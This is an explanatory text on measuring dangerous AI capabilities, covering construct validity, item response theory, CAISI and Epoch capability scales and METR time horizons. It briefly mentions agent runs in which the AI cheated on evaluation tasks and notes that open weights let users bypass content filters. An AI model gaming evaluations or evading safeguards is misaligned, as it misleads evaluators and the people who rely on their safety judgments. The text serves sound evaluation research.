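AI evaluations often leave unclear what a capability belongs to. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its architecture and parameters, and treat everything else, including the prompt, the sampling method and content filters, as background conditions. They regard this definition as a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model, so a system that chains many model calls together is better treated as a new model.

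Other choices make sense for other decisions:

| Subject | A claim about it | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | These weights can produce a working exploit | Whether to publish the weights |
| Model with tools | This agent can attack a small network alone | Whether to let agents run unsupervised |
| Product with safeguards | Customers can't get exploits from this service | Whether to launch a hosted product |
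| Human and model together | A novice can write an exploit with this model's help | Whether misuse by unskilled people is a serious risk |

Evidence about one subject, such as a product, may not transfer to another, such as the model inside it. A perfect content filter would stop a product from delivering an exploit, but the model would still be able to write one. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with a fragile glass in a protective box, which is still fragile and may break if the box is shaken hard enough. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so a test of the filtered product is the wrong evidence for deciding whether to publish them.

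The human-and-model pair causes the most disagreement. Voudouris and colleagues object that the result of an uplift study depends even more on the people than on the AI system, since team size, motivation and knowledge of ways around the safeguards all affect it. A randomly chosen control group partly answers this objection, because the two groups should be alike on average apart from their access to the model, but the result still applies only to people like those in the study. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about what users can do with a model from claims about the model itself. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware by itself.

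### Does the construct have to exist?

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this account, researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show the expected relations. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a simpler and stricter requirement, that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On their view, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid but do not make it valid.

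"Ability to assist biological weapons development" is a difficult construct on either view. A network for it might predict that models with higher scores are better at troubleshooting virology experiments and help novices more in a laboratory, and that they get worse if developers remove the relevant biology from their training data. Evaluators can check relations like these with safe tasks, but they can't check the relation to actual weapons development, which gives the construct its name. A model's general ability could also account for much of the pattern.

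They also can't borrow a network from research on people. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, visual puzzles that are a good indicator of reasoning ability in humans. Computer programs have outscored most people on them since the 1990s without being able to reason generally. Similarly, a person who can diagnose a failed virology experiment has probably worked in a laboratory and picked up many related skills, but a language model that can do the same may lack those skills.

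Borsboom's requirement is harder to meet because the definition of this construct refers to consequences. "Poisonous" is defined in a similar way. Poisons have a common effect, but they work by different mechanisms and share no single chemical property. Models that could assist a weapons programme might likewise have little in common. One might supply specialist knowledge, while another might be unusually good at explaining things to beginners. A model's ability to assist might also fall without any change in the model, for example if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders more strictly. Its test scores wouldn't fall, so something other than this ability must cause them.

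One solution is to apply the causal requirement to a narrower attribute, such as skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, which could plausibly exist in a model and cause its answers. The claim that this skill would help someone build a weapon then needs a separate argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, describe how to make one. Researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In the biological case, one condition would be that troubleshooting is a bottleneck for the actors in the threat model. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this approach compatible with Borsboom's, since his view concerns what validity is and theirs concerns how to justify a conclusion.

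Another solution is to keep the broad construct and treat the user's skills and resources as part of π. The evaluator would then measure how much a model helps people with different levels of training and access to materials. This handles the DNA example well, because stricter screening changes the context but not the model's disposition. But it would need far more data than any uplift study is likely to collect.

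### When one success is enough

Burden doubts that "dangerous capabilities" is a useful category. Most abilities are dangerous only in some contexts, so he would prefer evaluators to describe what a system can do in general, how reliably it can do it, and how and when that could lead to harm. Focusing on dangerous capabilities can also lead evaluators to overlook risks from useful ones. For example, a medical system may be dangerous because it isn't capable enough to give some groups of patients adequate care.

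Security analysts can accept most of this. Skill at finding vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and a threat model specifies the context in which the skill would cause harm. "Dangerous capability" is reasonable shorthand as long as a threat model accompanies it.

Burden's more serious objection is that safety evaluators treat a capability as "the mere possibility of behaviour", when it ought to indicate what a system will do consistently. Evaluators can't predict how a system will normally behave from one harmful output, or conclude that it is safe because they didn't find any.

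But an attacker may need only one success. Harding and Sharadin say in a footnote that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. At a 3% success rate per run, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success in 23 runs and a 95% chance in 100. If v is "at least one working exploit in 100 runs", the model's behaviour is consistent enough to meet Burden's requirement, although an evaluator who looked only at single runs would call the model unreliable.

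This argument depends on attempts taking little time or money and on the attacker being able to recognise a success. Both conditions often hold for exploits, because an attacker can test them on a private copy of the software. They are much less likely to hold in biology. A novice with 100 sets of laboratory advice, three of them correct, can't easily tell which three to follow. It also matters whether the 3% describes repeated runs on one target or single runs on many. If a model always succeeds against three systems in every hundred and never against the rest, retrying won't help an attacker break into a particular hospital, but a criminal who will accept any victim can succeed by trying more targets.

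Burden is still right that possibility alone is too low a bar. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every token at random. It could print any exploit ever written, but the chance is too small to worry about. The model in the example succeeds far more often, so an evaluator who reports that a model "can" develop an exploit should also report how often it succeeded and what each attempt cost.

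## Estimating ability and difficulty with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) compares many models on many tasks to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from hard tasks. It starts from a table like the invented one below, where 1 marks a success, 0 a failure, and a dash a task the model never attempted.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
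| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Model D | – | – | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Models B and D have the same percentage, but D attempted only the two hardest tasks and solved one that B failed. A and D had identical results on the tasks they both attempted. D is therefore probably closer to A in ability than its percentage suggests. IRT formalizes this kind of reasoning to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty.

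### From ability to a chance of success

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter formula, also known as the Rasch formula:

P = σ(θ − b)

As before, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference θ − b into a probability of success, P. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7, on every task.

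The two-parameter formula adds the task's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

On a task with discrimination a = 1.2 and difficulty b = 1, a model with ability θ = 0 has a σ(−1.2) ≈ 0.23 chance of success, and a model with θ = 1.5 has a σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65 chance. If a were 3, the same two models would have chances of about 0.05 and 0.82, so a single attempt would be much better evidence of which model was stronger. If a were 0.3, their chances would be about 0.43 and 0.54, and the result would be close to a coin toss for both. A cyber task might have low discrimination because success depends on luck, or because a faulty grader rejects some correct solutions.

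Even a very weak model sometimes guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question. A three-parameter formula allows for this by setting a minimum probability of a correct answer, such as 25% for a question with four options.

### Fitting the parameters

Analysts cannot observe θ, a or b directly, so they search for the values that make the observed results most likely. Suppose a model attempts three tasks with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. It solves the two easier ones and fails the hardest. Under the one-parameter formula, a model at θ = 0 would produce this pattern with a probability of 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27. The probability rises to 0.33 at θ = 0.8 and falls to 0.23 at θ = 2. It peaks at about θ = 0.8, which is the estimate of the model's ability.

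When models attempt the same tasks, the one-parameter estimate depends only on how many they solve. A model that solved the tasks of difficulty −1 and 1 but failed the one of difficulty 0 would also get 0.8, though an auditor might want to investigate such an odd pattern with person-fit statistics. Under the two-parameter formula, each success counts in proportion to the task's discrimination, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates, as Jo and Wilson point out.

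Difficulty matters more when the tests differ. Jo and Wilson tried several theories of capability on seven small open models, using harmless language tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tests of word categories and sarcasm, but its estimated ability was higher for word categories because those questions were harder.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the tasks' properties as well as the models' abilities. With N models and M tasks, the two-parameter formula has N + 2M unknowns, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains. A fit with 192 models and a 520-item benchmark would have 1,232 unknowns. The analyst can estimate them all at once, or can use *marginal maximum likelihood*. This method assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over that curve to estimate the tasks' properties. It then holds those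 properties fixed while estimating each model's ability.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability of success unchanged. Analysts must therefore set it by convention, such as by making the average difficulty zero.

### One dimension and local independence

These formulas assume that a single number, θ, can describe a model's ability on every task. If a model is good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at moving through a network, no single θ will describe it well. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes one way to detect such cases. The method gives each model and each task a position on a map, as well as an overall ability or difficulty. A model close to a task on the map is more likely to solve it than those overall values suggest. A model of middling ability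 that is close to the exploit tasks might therefore deserve more attention from a security analyst than its rank implies.

The formulas also assume *local independence*, which means that among models of equal ability, solving one task doesn't change the chance of solving another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* notes that this assumption can fail even when a model starts each task with no memory of the last. If two challenges depend on the same obscure trick, a model that knows the trick will tend to solve both. Jo and Wilson add that the same people usually write all the questions in a benchmark, so a model that copes badly with their phrasing may fail many questions for the same reason.

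### Where a test is precise

A task's *information* measures how much an attempt at it narrows the estimate of a model's ability. Under the two-parameter formula it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of success, and the information approaches zero when success or failure is almost certain. Under local independence, the information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

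Thirty tasks with a = 1.2 and b = 1 give total information of 30 × 1.44 × 0.25, or 10.8, for a model at θ = 1, so the standard error of its ability estimate is about 0.30. A model at θ = −1 has only an 8% chance of solving each task, so the total falls to 3.3 and the standard error rises to 0.55. This model solves 2.5 of the 30 tasks on average, while a model at θ = −2 solves 0.8. With so few successes, chance can easily hide the difference between them.

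A test meant to detect whether a model has reached a threshold therefore needs tasks with difficulty near that threshold. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how tasks of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow range, while tasks of varied difficulty cover a wider range with less precision at each level. The table compares standard errors for two ways of choosing 30 tasks, all with a = 1.2.

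| Model's ability | All 30 tasks at b = 1 | Ten tasks each at b = −1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

If the threshold is at θ = 1, an evaluator could be about 95% confident that a model is below it once the model's estimated ability is half a unit lower on the concentrated test, or about 0.7 units lower on the varied test. Halving either margin takes four times as many tasks.

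These figures can make a test look more precise than it is. If the 30 tasks were ten tasks in three near-identical versions, the true standard error at θ = 1 would be 0.53. ExploitBench similarly awards up to 16 flags for progress on each of its 41 vulnerabilities, so an analyst who counted all 656 flags as independent tasks would badly overstate the test's precision. The formula also treats a and b as known, but analysts estimate them from a limited number of models.

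### CAISI's overall and cyber scales

CAISI uses the one-parameter formula, citing its simplicity and strong predictive performance. In its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scaled the abilities so that a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a given task.

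| Model | Ability, with 95% interval | Odds relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 12.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.76 times |

Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the formula predicts that its odds of solving any given task are almost exactly three times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task 50% of the time, Opus should solve it 75% of the time, and if DeepSeek solves it 10% of the time, Opus should solve it 25% of the time. DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is less certain. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead has a 95% interval of about ±54 points, which just includes zero.

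A 400-point gain on CAISI's cyber scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* instead describes a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for a task the model already solves half the time. The two are close when success is rare, since ten times the odds would raise a 1% probability to about 9%. An attacker who can easily retry may care most about such improvements.

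The overall scale doesn't measure danger. CAISI weighted the five domains equally in the fit for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so cyber results count for a fifth of the total. A single score also can't show how DeepSeek's strengths differ from those of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek matches or beats Opus on all three mathematics benchmarks but trails it on capture-the-flag challenges, by 32% to 46%. An analyst who knew only the overall scores would have expected Opus to lead on both.

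The mathematics benchmarks also add little information about the strongest models. In CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models in the results table scored at least 95% on each benchmark. A problem that a model has a 97% chance of solving provides less than an eighth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect policy conclusions. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI showed the gap between the US and China widening, whereas the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed it staying roughly constant. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out picking them to suit the result but doesn't make them the right benchmarks. IRT can correct for models attempting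 different tasks from the same pool, but it can't determine which tasks belong in the pool.

CAISI fitted a separate cyber scale for GLM-5.2, using ExploitBench, its own capture-the-flag set, and results from two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The older results help place earlier models on the same scale as recent ones. A single score would not have shown that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale but matched GPT-5.2, which is about two months older than Opus 4.6, on the overall scale.

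On the cyber scale, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a 200-point difference multiplies them by about 3.2 (√10), close to the factor of three on the overall scale. But the same score on the two scales doesn't mean the same thing, because the scores come from different tasks.

A cyber score also means something different when it comes from only part of the suite, as Kimi K3's did. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wide interval, which accounts for having only 41 tasks but not for the possibility that exploit development poorly predicts the model's other cyber skills. Results for other models suggest that this possibility matters. If each benchmark percentage is treated as a model's chance of solving a typical task, it can be roughly converted to CAISI's points. Claude Mythos Preview is then about 115 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but about 40 points behind it on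 the capture-the-flag set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies similar mathematics to whole benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, and its formula predicts a model's percentage on each one:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that works like discrimination. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

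Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about the model's ability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and members of its AGI safety team helped write. One suggested use of the method is detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress.

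The ECI is useful for tracking long-term trends because it connects benchmarks taken by different generations of models. It is less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and a security analyst might worry about exactly that kind of model. Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for software engineering and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each test-taker, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

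### Two meanings of accuracy

A percentage with an error margin can describe performance on the tasks in a benchmark or on a wider population of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others. Every run gives 50%, so benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. But another 100 tasks from the same source might have been easier or harder, so the estimate of generalized accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving every task, one run again has a standard error of five points, but averaging ten runs reduces it to 1.6, even for generalized accuracy.

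CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 may mix the two kinds of error. The standard error for the capture-the-flag set matches the usual formula for generalized accuracy. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% with a standard error of 1.1 points. If that standard error accounted for the choice of vulnerabilities, the model's scores on the 41 vulnerabilities would have a standard deviation of only about seven points, roughly the value of one flag. Such a small spread seems unlikely, so the standard error probably describes performance on those 41 vulnerabilities alone. A reader comparing the two benchmarks might wrongly conclude that ExploitBench is the more precise measure of general cyber ability.

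Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, statistical methods closely related to the one-parameter formula. These methods treat the tasks' difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimate how widely the difficulties vary. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 language models on three general-ability benchmarks, none of which tests hazardous skills. Mixed models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average does when their assumptions hold.

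They also separate variation between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On one set, word problems about tables, the models tended to give consistent results on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less and the models were less consistent. This kind of analysis could help show how much an attacker gains by retrying against one target, since retrying helps only if a model's results on that target vary from run to run.

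The relevance of generalized accuracy depends on the population of tasks it refers to. CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges all come from one training platform, so even a perfect estimate would describe only how well a model does on similar challenges and wouldn't establish how it would do against a company's network.

### Too few models, and too many relatives

Exams for people can draw on thousands of test-takers. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) includes results from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, but few evaluators of dangerous capabilities have access to nearly that many, and CAISI's overall scale uses 35.

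With few models and tasks, a fit can fail even when the results look tidy. In the invented table that opened this section, no model fails a task and then solves a harder one. Yet every model that attempted Task 1 solved it, so its estimated difficulty falls without limit, and Task 4's rises without limit because no model solved it. Task 3 perfectly separates A and D from B and C, so the two-parameter formula keeps fitting better as the task's discrimination grows, which leaves no finite estimate for the discrimination.

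Difficulty estimates can also be wrong for tasks that hardly separate models. Analysts often write the two-parameter formula as σ(cθ + β), where c is the discrimination, and calculate the difficulty as b = −β/c. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this ratio becomes unstable when c is close to zero. If β is −0.5, lowering c from 0.10 to 0.02 raises the difficulty from 5 to 25. Small errors in c can therefore make a task look much harder than it is, and one such task can dominate the average for a whole subject.

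Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how unstable these estimates can be. They fitted the two-parameter formula to eight benchmarks with up to 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones by mistake, or answer truthfully, so "ability" here mostly means a tendency to behave safely and says nothing about hazardous skills. (Three factors accounted for most of the differences between models.)

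One study checked its discrimination estimates by splitting the models at random into two halves and fitting each half separately. It took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured their discrimination in the other. On average, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, which has a similar purpose. Many of the items had apparently ranked high in the first half by chance.

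The remedy is *regularization*, which here means adding assumptions that make extreme values less plausible. A prior distribution on discrimination pulls very high estimates towards typical ones, and another does the same for a parameter related to difficulty. The retained share rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Part of that rise was inevitable, because lowering exaggerated estimates in the first half leaves them less room to fall in the second. The estimates became more trustworthy, but the comparison doesn't show that regularization helped select better items.

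The check may still be too lenient because many of the models are related. Alibaba's Qwen family alone supplies 36 of the 192. A random split puts members of the same family in both halves, so a quirk they share can look like a stable property of an item. Related models also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. For example, if the 192 models came in families of eight and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only about as much evidence as 43 unrelated models.

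Discrimination also seems to vary more than difficulty between versions of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares language versions of two general-ability benchmarks, MGSM and MMLU. Under the one-parameter formula, the rank correlation of item difficulties between languages averages about 0.5 on both benchmarks. Discrimination is substantially less stable. Estimates were consistent within each language, so random error probably isn't the main reason for the differences between languages.

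Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter formula on all of them. But with 35 models, estimating a separate discrimination for every task would produce many implausible values. CAISI's simpler formula is therefore a reasonable choice for ranking models, as long as nobody assumes that all its tasks separate models equally well.

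### Adaptive testing

With calibrated tasks, an evaluator doesn't need to give every model the whole test. In *computerized adaptive testing*, a program picks the task with the most information at the current ability estimate, runs it, updates the estimate and picks again. Suppose every available task has a = 1.2 and the program starts by assuming the model is probably near θ = 0. It first picks a task with b = 0. If the model succeeds, the estimate rises to about 0.44, so the program next picks a task with b near 0.44. If the model fails that task, the estimate drops to about 0.09.

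Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had left out of the calibration. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full scores on three of the benchmarks, a reduction of 97–99% compared with running every item. Kipnis and colleagues similarly used IRT in 2025 to shorten six general-ability benchmarks, with 28,632 items in all, to less than 3% of their original size, according to a post about the safety work that is also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

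Most of that saving comes from using fewer items, which a test of ten random items would also do. The adaptive tests had 18–34% less error than random ones of the same length. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, a random test would need about 15 to 23 items to match ten adaptive ones. But at 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks, although adaptive selection kept a clearer lead on a combined score for the whole suite.

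Adaptive testing could be more useful for cyber evaluations, where one attempt at a simulated network may use up to 100 million tokens. But an evaluator first has to run many models on such tasks to calibrate them, which requires the heavy computation that adaptive testing is supposed to avoid. A published score based on partial testing also needs an error margin. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gives no standard error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capture-the-flag score of 32%, although it gives one for every score it measured directly.

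The usual selection rule chooses tasks whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, which is best for estimating that ability precisely. A regulator who only needs to know whether the model has crossed a threshold would learn more from tasks near the threshold.

IRT may have least to offer for tasks that no model has yet solved. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model got the same result, because such items can't help to compare the models. In a dangerous capability test, however, dropping a task that no model has yet solved may mean missing the point at which a new model crosses the threshold. Evaluators who keep such a task need other evidence of how hard it is, such as how long a human expert takes to complete it.

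## Setting task difficulty independently of model scores

The time a human expert needs to complete a task is useful to know even when models can solve it, because it doesn't depend on any model's score. When analysts fit an IRT model to scores alone, a high difficulty means only that many models failed the task, and a low ability means only that a model failed tasks that others tended to solve. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular. The fit doesn't identify what makes a task hard, so two tasks could have the same difficulty even if one requires obscure knowledge of a file format and the other requires a long chain of simple steps. Evaluators also can't use the fit to build a new task of a chosen difficulty.

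They also object that the estimates depend on which models the evaluator includes. Adding strong models or removing weak ones can change every number on the scale, even though a model's capability doesn't depend on which other models are tested. They think the risk is greater with AI than with people, because evaluators have few models to test and many of those are closely related.

### What the psychometric reply covers

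Psychometricians have a standard answer to the worry about populations. If the IRT formula is right, the relations between tasks come out the same whoever takes the test. Consider two tasks with difficulties 0 and 1 under the one-parameter formula. The odds that a model solves the first and fails the second, as against the reverse, are

e^(θ − 0) / e^(θ − 1) = e ≈ 2.7

The model's ability cancels, so among models that solve exactly one of the two tasks, about 73% will have solved the easier one, whether the models are weak or strong. Using a different set of models may change the scale's zero point or the size of its units, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but an analyst can convert between the two scales if they share some tasks.

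The answer works only where the formula fits, which is doubtful for AI models. If developers train a new generation heavily on web security, web challenges become easier for these models while memory-corruption challenges stay as hard as before, and no conversion can reconcile the old difficulties with the new ones. One reason to take this seriously is that statistical tests rejected the one-parameter formula on all eight of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives another: two factor analyses of language models, only months apart, found different underlying factors.

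Even a perfect fit would not remove the circularity. An evaluator would have stable difficulty estimates for the tasks that models had attempted, but she still wouldn't know why those tasks were hard, or the difficulty of tasks that nobody can safely run.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's solution is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success against the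 logarithm of human time:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task and β controls how fast the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the human time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the same discrimination for all tasks. The curve uses only one agent's results, so testing other agents can't change it.

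Suppose an agent solves 77% of the tasks that take a person half an hour and 35% of those that take four hours. Its log-odds of success, using natural logarithms, are 1.2 and −0.6. Half an hour to four hours is three doublings, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling, and β is 0.6. The log-odds reach zero two doublings above half an hour, so the 50% horizon is two hours.

| Human time | Agent's chance of success |
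|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, the agent reaches that 2.3 doublings below two hours, at about 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. If β were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes. On the original curve, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

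Which horizon matters depends on the threat model. Tasks well beyond the 50% horizon may matter if an attacker can easily retry. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the relevant measure is the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. It also doesn't measure uplift, since the agent works alone.

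The UK AI Security Institute applies the same method to cyber tasks, so its horizon is more relevant to a security analyst than METR's, which combines cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An analyst therefore can't assume that a horizon for software holds for troubleshooting a virology experiment.

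### Current horizons and the changing task suite

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

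METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The Information reported from it that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold each year. They would grow a little more than threefold at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months (cited in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*).

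These figures are less certain than they look. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. A doubling time computed from o1 and Opus 4.6 alone would be 3.4 months using the central estimate, 4.8 months using the bottom of the interval, and 2.1 months using the top. A trend fitted to many models is steadier, but any claim that progress has just accelerated depends heavily on the newest models.

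The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Setting an upper bound on an agent's horizon requires tasks that the agent fails, just as setting an upper bound on ability does in IRT. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

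METR (2026) had already enlarged that suite in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite reduced the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the measured horizon of an agent whose limit lay among the long tasks could be up to twice its true value, an error equal to about four months of the trend. The November suite adds still longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says their human times are also estimated.

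Revisions can also change the horizons of old models. The FAQ on METR's tracker gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee's figure from the newer suite is 3 hours. The model was presumably the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements. Anyone comparing a horizon with a fixed safety threshold would need to know which versions of the suite and analysis produced it, and how METR scored runs in which the agent cheated.

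### How well human time tracks difficulty for models

The logistic curve is useful because success falls as human time rises, but success also varies a great deal among tasks of the same length. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time must separate the tasks it always solved from those it never solved. The curve doesn't show this split because it gives every two-hour task a predicted success rate close to 50%.

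Human completion times also depend on who attempts the tasks. METR's contractors lack the background an employee would have, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need for the same task at work. An insider who already knows the target's network would be faster still. The averages include only successful attempts, which could make a task look easier than it is if most people gave up. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and drawn from METR's own peers. Difficulty estimates based on these times therefore still depend on the population tested, but that population is now people, who don't change every few months as models do.

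His complaint about realism matters more for security. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, including automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, few limits on resources and little punishment for mistakes. An attack on a defended network differs from METR's tasks in at least three of these ways. A stealthy intrusion might take a person as many hours as a software project, but an agent that makes many small errors and corrects them later would do much worse at the intrusion.

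METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on their real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Some attacks consist mostly of steps with a clear test of success, such as whether an exploit works, and METR's trend may describe these better than it describes research. Choosing a target or planning a long campaign looks more like the work on which models have lagged.

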